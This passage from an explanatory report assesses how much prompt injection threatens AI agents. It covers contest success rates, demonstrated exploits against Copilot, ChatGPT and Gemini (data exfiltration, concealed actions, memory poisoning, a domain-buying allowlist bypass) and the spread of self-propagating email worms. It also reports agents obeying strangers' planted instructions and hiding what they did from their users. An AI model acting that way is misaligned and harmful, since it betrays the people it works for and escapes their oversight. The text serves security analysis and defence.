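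The researchers examined a sample of the emails and found no instructions for an AI assistant. The senders had used the invisible characters to disguise words that a mail filter might associate with fraud, while recipients saw a normal loan offer. The technique had moved from prompt injection to phishing that still targeted people.

The disguise may not have helped much. In Microsoft's email protection service, checks that didn't depend on spotting the hidden characters, such as sender reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system classifies such messages the same way with or without the characters. The characters also made the campaign easier to find, since ordinary mail hardly ever contains them. The wider campaign started before the senders adopted the technique and continued after they dropped it, which suggests their business didn't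 depend on it.

Microsoft concludes that criminals can quickly adopt methods from AI security research for established kinds of crime. The timing supports this, though the senders could have found the characters on their own. Spammers have used other invisible characters to confuse filters for years, so switching to these was a small change.

These senders could reach millions of business mailboxes, and they used a technique best known for hiding instructions from people while leaving them readable to AI. Yet in the sampled messages, they wrote only for human readers. They may have judged that too few recipients had an agent worth attacking, or they may never have considered attacking agents. A small number of the other messages may have carried instructions for AI, but the sample makes it unlikely that the campaign as a whole was aimed at agents.

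### What the statistics would miss

All the complaint figures are too low, because many victims never report. AARP, the American organisation for older people, notes that fraud is often underreported. The FBI warns that its total for ransomware losses is artificially low, because some companies don't state their losses and the total excludes lost business and repairs. Victims of a hijacked agent might report even less often, because they may see no sign of the attack.

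None of the FBI's 26 crime types is specific to losses that pass through an AI agent. If a company's agent paid a false invoice, the complaint would probably go under business email compromise, just as it would if an employee had paid it. The complaint might also get the "AI Related" label, but that label also covers complaints about cloned voices.

Verizon sorts what attackers do into seven main categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. "Social" refers to influencing human behaviour, so a case where an agent follows a stranger's instruction doesn't clearly belong there. One investigator might record it as hacking and another as an error in how the company set up its software.

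Incident investigators examine logs and reconstruct what happened, so they are more likely to notice a hijacked agent than clerks who record complaints. Mandiant does not list attacks through agents among the leading ways intruders got in during 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. This is reasonable evidence that attacks on agents were not yet a large share of serious intrusions. It is weaker evidence about small payment frauds, because few victims of those would hire Mandiant.

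The figures also arrive late. Verizon's data end in October 2025 and the FBI's in December 2025, so neither covers anything that criminals began doing in 2026. Even in later reports, a modest shift could be hard to detect. Reported losses from business email compromise fell by $177 million in 2024 and rose by $276 million in 2025. Criminals could take $100 million a year through agents, in about 800 frauds of average size, without changing the total by more than it already varies from year to year.

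## Controlled experiments: how often agents obey injected instructions

Most figures on how often agents obey planted instructions come from experiments, because crime statistics don't record this. Researchers give an agent a legitimate task, such as summarising unread email, and plant an instruction in one of the messages. They then run the agent and check the result against a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a successful attack. For an attack on invoices, the rule might require the agent to send the right file to the attacker's address.

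The same agent can have very different attack success rates depending on what counts as a success and which attempts are included. A rule that counts any attempt to send mail gives a higher rate than one that also requires the correct address and attachment. The rate will be low if researchers count every try by every beginner, and far higher if they use only attacks that have already worked on another agent.

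### Fixed attacks

The best-known early test is AgentDojo, which academic researchers published in 2024. It pairs realistic tasks with planted instructions and records whether the agent obeys them and whether it still finishes the user's task. It tracks task completion because an agent that ignored everything in its inbox would be safe but useless.

Tests of this generation typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates. These stay the same as developers train new models, so a model can learn to resist their wording and little else. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, wrote new attacks for one agent in AgentDojo, and the attacks' success rate rose from 11% to 81%. The model in that agent is now out of date, but later models have shown the same weakness.

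*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared older tests with attacks written for a contest. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, obeyed fewer than 5% of the attacks in AgentDojo but 32% of those from the contest. GPT-5 obeyed at most 0.2% of attacks in the older agent tests and about 23% of the contest attacks. Part of these gaps arises because contestants had refined their attacks over many tries. Criminals can do the same, so a low rate against old attack templates is not very reassuring.

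### An email assistant under attack

Of the tests so far, the same contest most closely resembles an attack by a fraudster who can reach an email assistant just by sending mail. It ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails, 208,095 of them distinct.

A simulated user asked an assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about a project, and the contestant's email was among the messages. To succeed, the contestant had to get the assistant to send a set text to a set address. In the hardest version, the text had to include a profit forecast from another email, so this version tested exfiltration. Each version also had at least one defence, usually a detector that checked incoming email for injections.

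In the first phase, contestants submitted about 371,000 emails. The assistant retrieved about 362,000 of them, which fall into two groups of almost equal size:

| First phase | No detector flagged the email | A detector flagged the email |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in the group | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant used its sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| It also chose the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
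| It also sent the right text | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 emails at the bottom of the first column, fewer than 1% of all submissions, counted as successes. Flagged emails were about seven times as likely as unflagged ones to produce the right message (11.7% against 1.7%). Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading detection and getting the agent to act. A fraudster who adds an instruction to a false invoice would face the same trade-off, because the instructions that work best on agents would probably also get more of the emails blocked.

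Assistants that obeyed injected instructions often carried them out incorrectly. Of the 7,200 unflagged emails that triggered the sending tool, fewer than half caused the assistant to send the right text to the right address. In a payment fraud, a mistake in the account number would mean the criminal received no money.

Teams that eventually beat a detector based on the email's wording failed 89 times first, on average. For a second language model that judged whether an email contained an injection, the average was 506. A few very persistent teams probably raise these averages, which exclude teams that never succeeded. In the second phase the organisers strengthened the defences, and nobody beat all the defences together when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which change helped most.

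The contest used two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was easier to hijack with longer inboxes than with only two emails, and real users tend to have a lot of mail. To test newer models, Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the methods that had worked in the contest. 90 (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the failed attacks, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. The difference between the two models also suggests that an email assistant running on a cheap model could be much easier to hijack than one running on the vendor's best model.

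### Actions hidden from the user

An attack can fail even if the agent obeys, because the agent may mention what it did and the owner may step in. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which an attack succeeded only if the agent obeyed and its reply did not reveal the attack. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the contest over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design it.

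The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or healthcare. In 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains an injected instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user reads a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

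A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included whether it hid the attack, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the first and two used only the second. No real users took part, so the contest judged concealment by whether the reply contained clues. A suspicious owner might still have found the harmful action in the agent's activity log.

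The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had low rates. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against tool-use agents, 3.1% against computer-use agents and 2.5% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real coding sessions, which may resemble the data that developers use for safety training.

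More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored almost the same on a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between that score and the attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. A developer's training methods seem to matter more than a model's capability, so criminals can't count on new models being easier or harder to hijack.

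Contestants had advantages that criminals would lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, knew which action they had to trigger, and saw how the agent responded. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their extra safety filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are to a single message. But the rates may be too low in one respect, because they include all the contestants' failed attempts, while a criminal who found a payload that worked would keep sending it.

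### Reusing an attack that works

To see how well successful attacks carry over between models, the organisers ran 2,679 of them against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed 2.5% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 53%. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the contest, obeyed 16%.

Attacks carried over much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. One contestant found a text that, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

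A criminal usually can't tell which model reads a stranger's mail, so an attack that beats the best-defended agents would be especially useful. It would also be hard to find. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded roughly 60 times, even with all the advantages of the contest. Many successful attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the same model.

Simple attacks take less effort, but they mostly work on weaker agents. Whether those agents are worth attacking depends on what they are allowed to do and how many businesses still use them.

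### One attempt and many

A low rate per attempt can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, so repeating them raises the chance of success less than it would if they were. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

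If the attempts had been independent, the formula would give a 79% chance of success after eight attempts and near certainty by 200. The 17.8% average probably combines situations in which the agent is easy to fool with others in which it is almost never fooled. For example, if an agent obeys 20% of attacks in half of all situations and none in the other half, the average is 10%, and the formula predicts a 99.5% chance of success after 50 attempts. The true chance is about 50%, because the attacker almost always succeeds within 50 attempts in the first kind of situation and never succeeds in the second.

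The Gray Swan contest had a similar pattern. Contestants made 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If they had spread those attempts evenly, and each had had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack. Only 13 did. Contestants didn't spread their attempts evenly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some scenarios were much harder than others.

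Repeating an attack therefore helps most against an agent that already has some weakness in the task. For a mass mailing, the total number of successes matters more than the chance of at least one. On average, that total is the number of agents reached times the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Newer models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that analysed the card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks on the model in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5 also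 improved on its predecessor.

According to OpenAI's figures from October 2026, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). It failed against about one direct injection in 10,000 and one indirect injection in 35.

The two companies' figures can't be used to rank their models, because the attacks and tasks differ. Even a single model's results can vary greatly with the setting. Attackers eventually beat Opus 4.6 in most of the graphical-interface tests, but it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. Anthropic and OpenAI have also since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these rates describe an earlier generation.

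In the Trajectory Labs test of recent Claude models, none of 720 attempts succeeded, but that doesn't show the true rate is zero. If all 720 were independent, it could still be as high as 0.4% (with 95% confidence). The attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so if the repeats added nothing new, there were in effect 72 trials and the true rate could be as high as 4%. The test is too small to show which figure is closer to the true rate. In the invoice example with invented figures, a compliance rate of 0.4% would make the added instruction profitable once agents read about 19% of mailboxes, while a rate of 4% would lower that threshold to about 2%.

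### Attacks made for gain

Most injection tests try to make an agent do something harmful without considering what the attacker would gain. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) examines attackers who want money or favours from a company's customer-service agent. The attacker is the customer, so this is direct injection. Zhang tested five models with 100 attack scripts written for ten kinds of business. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every reply, including their own, from 0 to 5 on how far the agent had gone along with the attack. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

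Success rates varied widely by type of business. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time on airline support, 28% at a hotel front desk, between 13% and 17% for a bank, a car dealer and a shopping service, and only 2% to 6% for healthcare, housing and second-hand sales. With about ten scripts for each business, the exact order is uncertain, but airline support clearly had the highest rate. After adjusting for differences between businesses, Zhang put the success rate at 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for the older GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1.

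The agents in this study had no tools and wrote only one reply. An agent that promised a refund hadn't paid it, and a real company might check the booking before paying. The rates measure how willing the agents were to break the company's rules, not how often the company would lose money.

In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a complete fraud. They gave coding agents office work, such as procurement and travel expenses, at fictional companies. While looking for help online, the agent found a guide that the attacker controlled. The guide first gave five rounds of correct advice, each of which the agent could check. It then presented an extra step as necessary, such as sending a signed letter outside the company, deleting data or running an untrusted program. The agent could always finish its task without that step.

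The study covered 56 situations, combining eight kinds of work with seven kinds of harm. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated company system recorded the harmful change, not if the agent merely said it had complied. The attack succeeded in 85.7% of situations against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, 67.9% against ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% against QwenCode running Qwen3.7-Plus. Four established injection methods had average success rates between 20% and 32% in the same situations.

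The earlier help accounted for much of the attack's success. Without it, the same final request succeeded in 25% of situations on Codex and 37.5% on ZCode. Adding the help also made two of the established methods more effective, with one rising from 25% to 55% on ZCode. The agents behaved as if a source that had been right five times deserved less scrutiny the sixth time, which is much the same effect that human confidence tricksters rely on. Xu and colleagues do not claim, however, that agents trust a source in the way people do.

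These rates look very high next to those in system cards, partly because of the scoring. Each attack got up to two tries per situation and counted as successful if either worked. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 85.7% over two tries would correspond to about 62% for one. The paper's breakdown by type of harm also contradicts itself. It reports that all three agents sent signed documents outside the company in every situation that tested this, but also that ZCode almost always resisted. The overall totals are therefore safer to use.

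The attack would also take work to set up, because the attacker has to know the company's procedure, what the agent is likely to search for and which authority it would accept. Herley's argument about the high cost of targeted attacks applies here, unless many companies follow the same procedure and one guide works for all of them. A fake guide does have one advantage over a human confidence trick, because the criminal needs no extra effort to seem patient and helpful to each new victim.

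An agent also has to find the guide. Xu and colleagues put harmless versions of the help pages on the public web and let ZCode search for answers. It found the planted page in 46 of 56 cases and followed its advice in 43. The companies and products in the study were invented, so the fake guides may have had few genuine ones to compete with. In the ten cases where ZCode didn't find the page, pages with similar titles ranked above it.

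The attack succeeded against GLM-5.1, an older model, in 25% of situations, compared with 67.9% for the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer model is quicker to carry out steps and stops less often to check. Vendors want agents that finish tasks with few interruptions, but here that tendency seems to have made the agent easier to defraud.

### From contestants to criminals

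Contestants in these experiments got feedback on their failed attempts. In LLMail-Inject they found out which stages each email had passed, and in the Gray Swan contest they could read the agent's response. Someone who sends a payload to a stranger's mailbox usually learns nothing unless it works. If an attacker with good feedback fails 89 or 506 times before the first success, an attacker without it may never succeed.

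Criminals can partly overcome that disadvantage by subscribing to a popular assistant and practising attacks on their own account. They would learn how the product responds in general, but not what else is in a victim's inbox, which permissions the victim has granted or which filters the victim's company uses. The vendor might also notice them practising.

Contestants are also given a target. In the Gray Swan scenarios, they knew the exact action they had to trigger. A fraudster writing to 100,000 businesses doesn't know which of them have an agent that can make payments, or what that agent would need to do to complete one. An attack that beats a well-defended model often works on others too, which helps the fraudster somewhat, but it can't make an agent use a permission it doesn't have.

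None of the experiments included the last step of a fraud, in which the criminal receives the money and keeps it. This step is easiest with refunds, because the company pays the attacker directly, without a money mule. But the company has the customer's booking and payment details, so it can refuse a suspicious refund or charge it back later.

If 100,000 emails reached assistants like those in LLMail-Inject and succeeded at the contest's rate of 0.8%, about 800 assistants would send the message the attacker wanted. If the message carried stolen data, the attacker could sell the data or use it for blackmail. If the attacker wanted a payment, the amount stolen would depend on how many of the 800 assistants could pay a bill without asking anyone and how many payments the banks let through.

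## Demonstrations on email, document and calendar assistants

The contests tested agents in scenarios the organisers had built. Security researchers also attack products that people already use, and usually report their findings to the maker before publishing. Their demonstrations show that an attack can get past a real product's permissions and filters and make the agent follow injected instructions. They are not evidence that anyone has suffered a loss, because the researchers play both attacker and victim.

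### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft's assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It can read the emails and files its user can access. In January 2025, the company Aim Security discovered that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending the user a single email. The flaw, nicknamed EchoLeak, is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the company and no access to Copilot. The attacker sends an employee a harmless-looking email and waits for the employee to ask Copilot for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent mail. Copilot retrieves the planted email along with internal material, follows the email's instruction, and releases confidential information in a web request that the attacker can observe. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack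 could expose anything Copilot was working with at that moment, including chat history and any files it had fetched.

EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click", which is a slight exaggeration. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to use Copilot afterwards. That requirement offers little protection in an office where people use Copilot every day. However, the attacker couldn't choose when the employee used Copilot or what they asked it, and so had limited control over what leaked.

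Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the attacker couldn't have it forward a file. The researchers had to get past a detector for planted instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a restriction on which outside sites those answers could contact. If they had got past only the first two, the attack would still have worked, but the employee would have had to click a link.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, so customers didn't have to install anything. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CISA also listed exploitation as "none" in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, but it made that assessment only three days after publication.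 Outsiders can't check Microsoft's statement, and victims would have had little to report, because Copilot's answer gave no sign that an outside email had influenced it.

Microsoft scored the severity of the EchoLeak flaw at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both scores measure potential damage. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a commercial AI system, but only researchers are known to have used it to do so.

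A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. A planted email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring software would necessarily have recorded it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of a criminal campaign using it.

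### Calendar invitations and Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attacks on Google Assistant and on the web and phone versions of Google's Gemini assistant. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Gemini deleted appointments, started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, revealed the user's location and leaked the subject lines of emails. It also controlled lights, windows and a boiler in a smart home.

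The user had to trigger each attack by asking Gemini about their calendar, mail or files. In the smart-home demonstration, Gemini acted only after the user also thanked it for the summary, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. The attacks that opened other apps, including Zoom, worked only on Android, because they relied on permissions specific to that system.

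The effects that attracted the most attention would earn a criminal little money. A fraudster has no obvious reason to control a stranger's boiler, and email subject lines are worth less than the documents EchoLeak could expose. The demonstration matters more for showing that content read through one tool could trigger an action through an unrelated one, since a calendar invitation could make the assistant operate smart-home devices.

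Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Before their public presentation that August, Google had added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that detects planted instructions. The researchers had rated 73% of the threats as high or critical risks, and estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them on its live products. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, said at the time that real attacks of this kind were "exceedingly rare".

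Google's measures didn't rule out new attacks through the same channel. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) describes a later flaw that let a malicious invite make Gemini write a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read if the event was visible to them. The attack extracted the data through a calendar edit, which any assistant that manages appointments must be able to make. Google has reportedly fixed this flaw too.

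### Answers that deceive the reader

An assistant without access to anything valuable can still expose its user to phishing. In May 2026, the security company Permiso disclosed ChatGPhish, a flaw in how ChatGPT summarised web pages. Content that an attacker had hidden in a page, such as a phishing link, could appear in ChatGPT's answer. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) stresses that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT. It relies on users trusting the answer, clicking the link and falling for whatever is behind it. No fix was apparent at the time of disclosure. eWeek describes what attackers could do with the flaw but does not mention any known victims.

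Two months earlier, Permiso had shown the same weakness in Copilot's email summaries. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that text planted in an email could add a false security alert to the summary. Permiso notes that another group, 0DIN, had documented a similar attack on Gemini. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that criminals are now experimenting with phishing emails aimed at both people and assistants.

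These attacks are social engineering, but they work only if the assistant repeats the attacker's link in its summary. If it does so in half of its summaries, readers must be twice as likely to click the link there as in an ordinary message for the attack to get as many clicks. The median click rate in Verizon's simulated email campaigns was 1.4%, so the rate for summaries would have to be 2.8%. People may well trust an assistant that much more than a stranger's email, but these demonstrations did not measure whether they do. A planted web page also avoids email filters, though it reaches only people who ask for a summary of that page.

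The security company Forcepoint showed that hidden instructions could take over an email summariser. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, tested a laboratory system with no safeguards, and the planted text changed the summary in all ten runs. A commercial product would probably have caught some of these attempts, because a filter can look for hidden text and for commands. A later finding, from September 2026, involves no planted instruction.

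In the follow-up study, Gibney's team showed that an attack could work without either. They wrote emails containing a forged earlier conversation, which the summariser treated as part of the real exchange. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes six test emails that presented the forgery in different ways. According to a Japanese account, 三村's *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (2026), the team ran 60 tests, and false amounts and dates appeared in summaries.

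The summariser in this study could not make payments or send anything, so any harm would depend on someone acting on the false summary. Strictly speaking, a forged thread isn't prompt injection, because it contains no instruction for the model to follow. It misleads the model about the facts, as it might mislead a person. Even a model that never followed instructions from strangers would be vulnerable, because a summariser is meant to report what an email contains. A vendor can't remove this weakness by stripping out hidden text or blocking the routes by which data could leave.

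Forged threads could therefore be more attractive to fraudsters than planted instructions. A forged thread lacks the feature that let filters catch the planted instruction in the earlier invoice example. It might fool the owner as easily as the agent, so fraudsters would earn any payments made by agents on top of those made by people. A business can still protect itself in the usual way, by checking new bank details against its own records before paying.

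### When nobody reads the message first

In all the demonstrations on products described so far, a person had to ask the assistant for something. An unattended agent reads each message as it arrives, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a user to ask the right question. If thousands of companies used such agents, an attack could run in all of them within minutes of a mass mailing, leaving the vendor little time to react.

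People also delete messages that look wrong, often without thinking about it. If an agent processes the inbox alone, only the mail filter can stop an attacker's message from reaching it. The agent may already have acted on the message by the time the owner reads it.

The agent is also already logged in. A criminal who phishes an employee's password still has to log in with it, and may face a second login check or trigger an alert about an unfamiliar device. An agent uses permissions the employee has already granted, so its actions can look legitimate to the company's systems. As in ShadowLeak, those actions may also take place on the vendor's servers, where the company can't see them.

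An attack can persist from one session to another through an assistant's memory. Some assistants save notes about their users and include them in every later conversation. In 2024, a researcher demonstrated that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data from later chats. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat analysis that Forcepoint published in August 2026. In that analysis, text hidden on a web page is stored as a "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in an unrelated task.

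A fraudster could use this to deceive an agent in advance and would not need to reach it while it was handling a payment. Suppose an agent reads a false notice that a supplier has changed banks and saves the new account number. A month later the supplier sends a genuine invoice, and the agent pays the money into the fraudster's account. Anyone who examined the invoice would find nothing wrong with it. But the false number would have to stay saved until the payment, and a correction from the real supplier could overwrite it.

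### What still stands in the way

If an assistant can only read mail and write summaries for its owner, the worst result is a misleading summary. Aim Security notes that companies could also have kept EchoLeak's planted message away from Copilot by setting it to ignore emails from outside the company. With that setting, however, Copilot could not have helped with any of those emails.

Restricting where an agent can send data can stop a theft even after the agent has followed an injected instruction, but only if the vendor maintains the restrictions. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack they called ForcedLeak on Salesforce's Agentforce, which would send data only to approved web domains. One of those domains had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5 to receive the data.

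Products also differ in their tools, filters and permissions. An attack built around Gemini's control of Android apps is useless against Copilot, and it failed even on other versions of Gemini. The contests showed that some payloads work on many models, but an attack like EchoLeak also depends on flaws in one product's software, and the attacker has to find new flaws for each product.

A fix to a hosted assistant reaches every customer at once, whereas criminals can keep exploiting a flaw in traditional software for months because many customers are slow to install the update. But vendors took about four months to fix EchoLeak and about two to fix ShadowLeak. Researchers kept both flaws secret until then, as a criminal would. A vendor that detected a live attack might respond much faster, at least by temporarily switching off the feature.

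A criminal with a working attack on a popular assistant therefore has to choose between using it widely and using it for a long time. A mass mailing could reach many companies before the vendor reacted, but would probably expose the method. Attacking only a few carefully chosen targets might keep the method working for months, which would suit industrial spies better than invoice fraudsters.

Google's first listed remedy for the calendar attacks was to ask users to confirm sensitive actions. This is one of the simplest protections, but it doesn't suit unattended agents. An agent that asks before every payment needs someone there to answer, and an owner who wants to save time may turn off the confirmations. Vendors of unattended agents must rely more on layers of protection that work without a person.

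### The seven stages of "promptware"

Brodt and colleagues argue that the term "prompt injection" makes these attacks sound simpler than they are. They prefer "promptware", meaning prompts that work like malicious software, and divide a full attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the planted text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the text overcomes the model's refusals or other limits.
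3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model finds out which data and tools it can use.
4. Persistence: the instruction survives beyond one session.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other tools, users or systems.
7. Action on objective: the agent steals data, sends money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

An attack can skip stages. The Zoom demonstration involved no reconnaissance or command and control. Brodt and colleagues count the invitation as initial access, its continued presence in the calendar as persistence, opening Zoom as lateral movement, and streaming the video as the objective. The attack also had to get around the assistant's limits.

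One paper analysed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. In its table, 22 of them reached at least four stages, though its abstract gives the figure as 21. None reached more than five. The share that reached at least four rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. Only two attacks achieved command and control through the model itself.

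Almost all the entries are demonstrations by researchers, so the trend in the table shows what researchers tried and published, not what criminals were doing. The clearest exception is Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a cryptocurrency wallet in a public game. In November 2024, on the 482nd attempt, a player got it to transfer the game's prize, about $47,000 in real money.

The stage count depends partly on a broad definition of persistence. Nearly any planted email qualifies, because it only has to stay in the mailbox, where the assistant may retrieve it again. If this did not count as persistence, five of the 22 attacks, including EchoLeak, would drop to three stages, leaving 17 with four or more.

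An attack with more stages can fail at more points, so it isn't necessarily better for a criminal. If each stage works 80% of the time, independently of the others, a three-stage attack succeeds 51% of the time and a five-stage attack only 33%. A fraudster who can get a false invoice paid in two or three steps has no reason to add more. The list of stages is more useful to defenders, because it identifies several points where they can stop an attack after the model has read the planted text.

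### Email that spreads itself

Lateral movement is most dangerous when each victim's assistant infects others. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this in a laboratory. A planted email containing an instruction entered the archive that an AI email assistant consulted when drafting messages. The assistant copied the instruction, along with private data, into new drafts. When the user sent them, the recipients' assistants could also become infected.

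People still had to send the emails, so the worm could spread no faster than they wrote them. Brodt and colleagues describe its spread as sublinear, meaning it didn't accelerate as a fast computer worm can. The models used then are long out of date, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. But an unattended agent that sends its own replies wouldn't need a person to pass the worm on.

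In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) expects criminals or governments to try a worm that spreads through AI assistants. He imagines an attacker who spends months collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where an AI might read a message. The attacker waits until most people have connected AI to their inboxes, which he thinks could happen by early 2027. A single wave of messages then makes each assistant send out its owner's data and pass the attack on to the owner's contacts.

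Miessler's scenario depends on several conditions. Openly available models have to match the best commercial models of mid-2026, so that attackers can develop payloads without a vendor watching. Those payloads have to work on most of the assistants in use. The assistants must also have access to something valuable and permission to send messages without asking. Finally, each infected mailbox has to infect more than one other on average, or the worm dies out. That number is

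new infections = contacts reached × share with a suitable agent × share that obey

Suppose each infected agent writes to 200 contacts, and 5% of them have agents that both read and send mail unattended. That makes ten possible new victims, so the worm grows only if more than 10% of those agents obey and pass on the payload intact. If half of the contacts had such agents, the threshold would fall to 1%.

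A few exceptionally good attacks matter far more to a worm's spread than the average one. The average attack in the Gray Swan contest would have fallen short of the 10% threshold on every model, but the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time on every other model. At that rate, each infection in the first example would lead to 4.4 more. A real worm would probably do worse, because those attacks were designed for particular tasks and none had to copy itself accurately from one mailbox to the next.

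Contact lists also overlap, so many later messages would reach mailboxes the worm had already tried. If most of the vulnerable agents used the same product, the worm could spread quickly among that product's customers and hardly at all elsewhere. But the vendor could then stop most of the spread with a single update.

A worm that falls short of the threshold can still add victims to an ordinary mass mailing. If each infection leads to half of another on average, the total number of victims eventually doubles. For an attacker who already has a long list of addresses, that might not justify the extra attention the worm would draw. Miessler similarly argues that publishing stolen passwords all at once would prompt everyone to change them, while an attacker who used a few quietly could go unnoticed for months.

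## Tests of defences: how much they raise an attacker's costs

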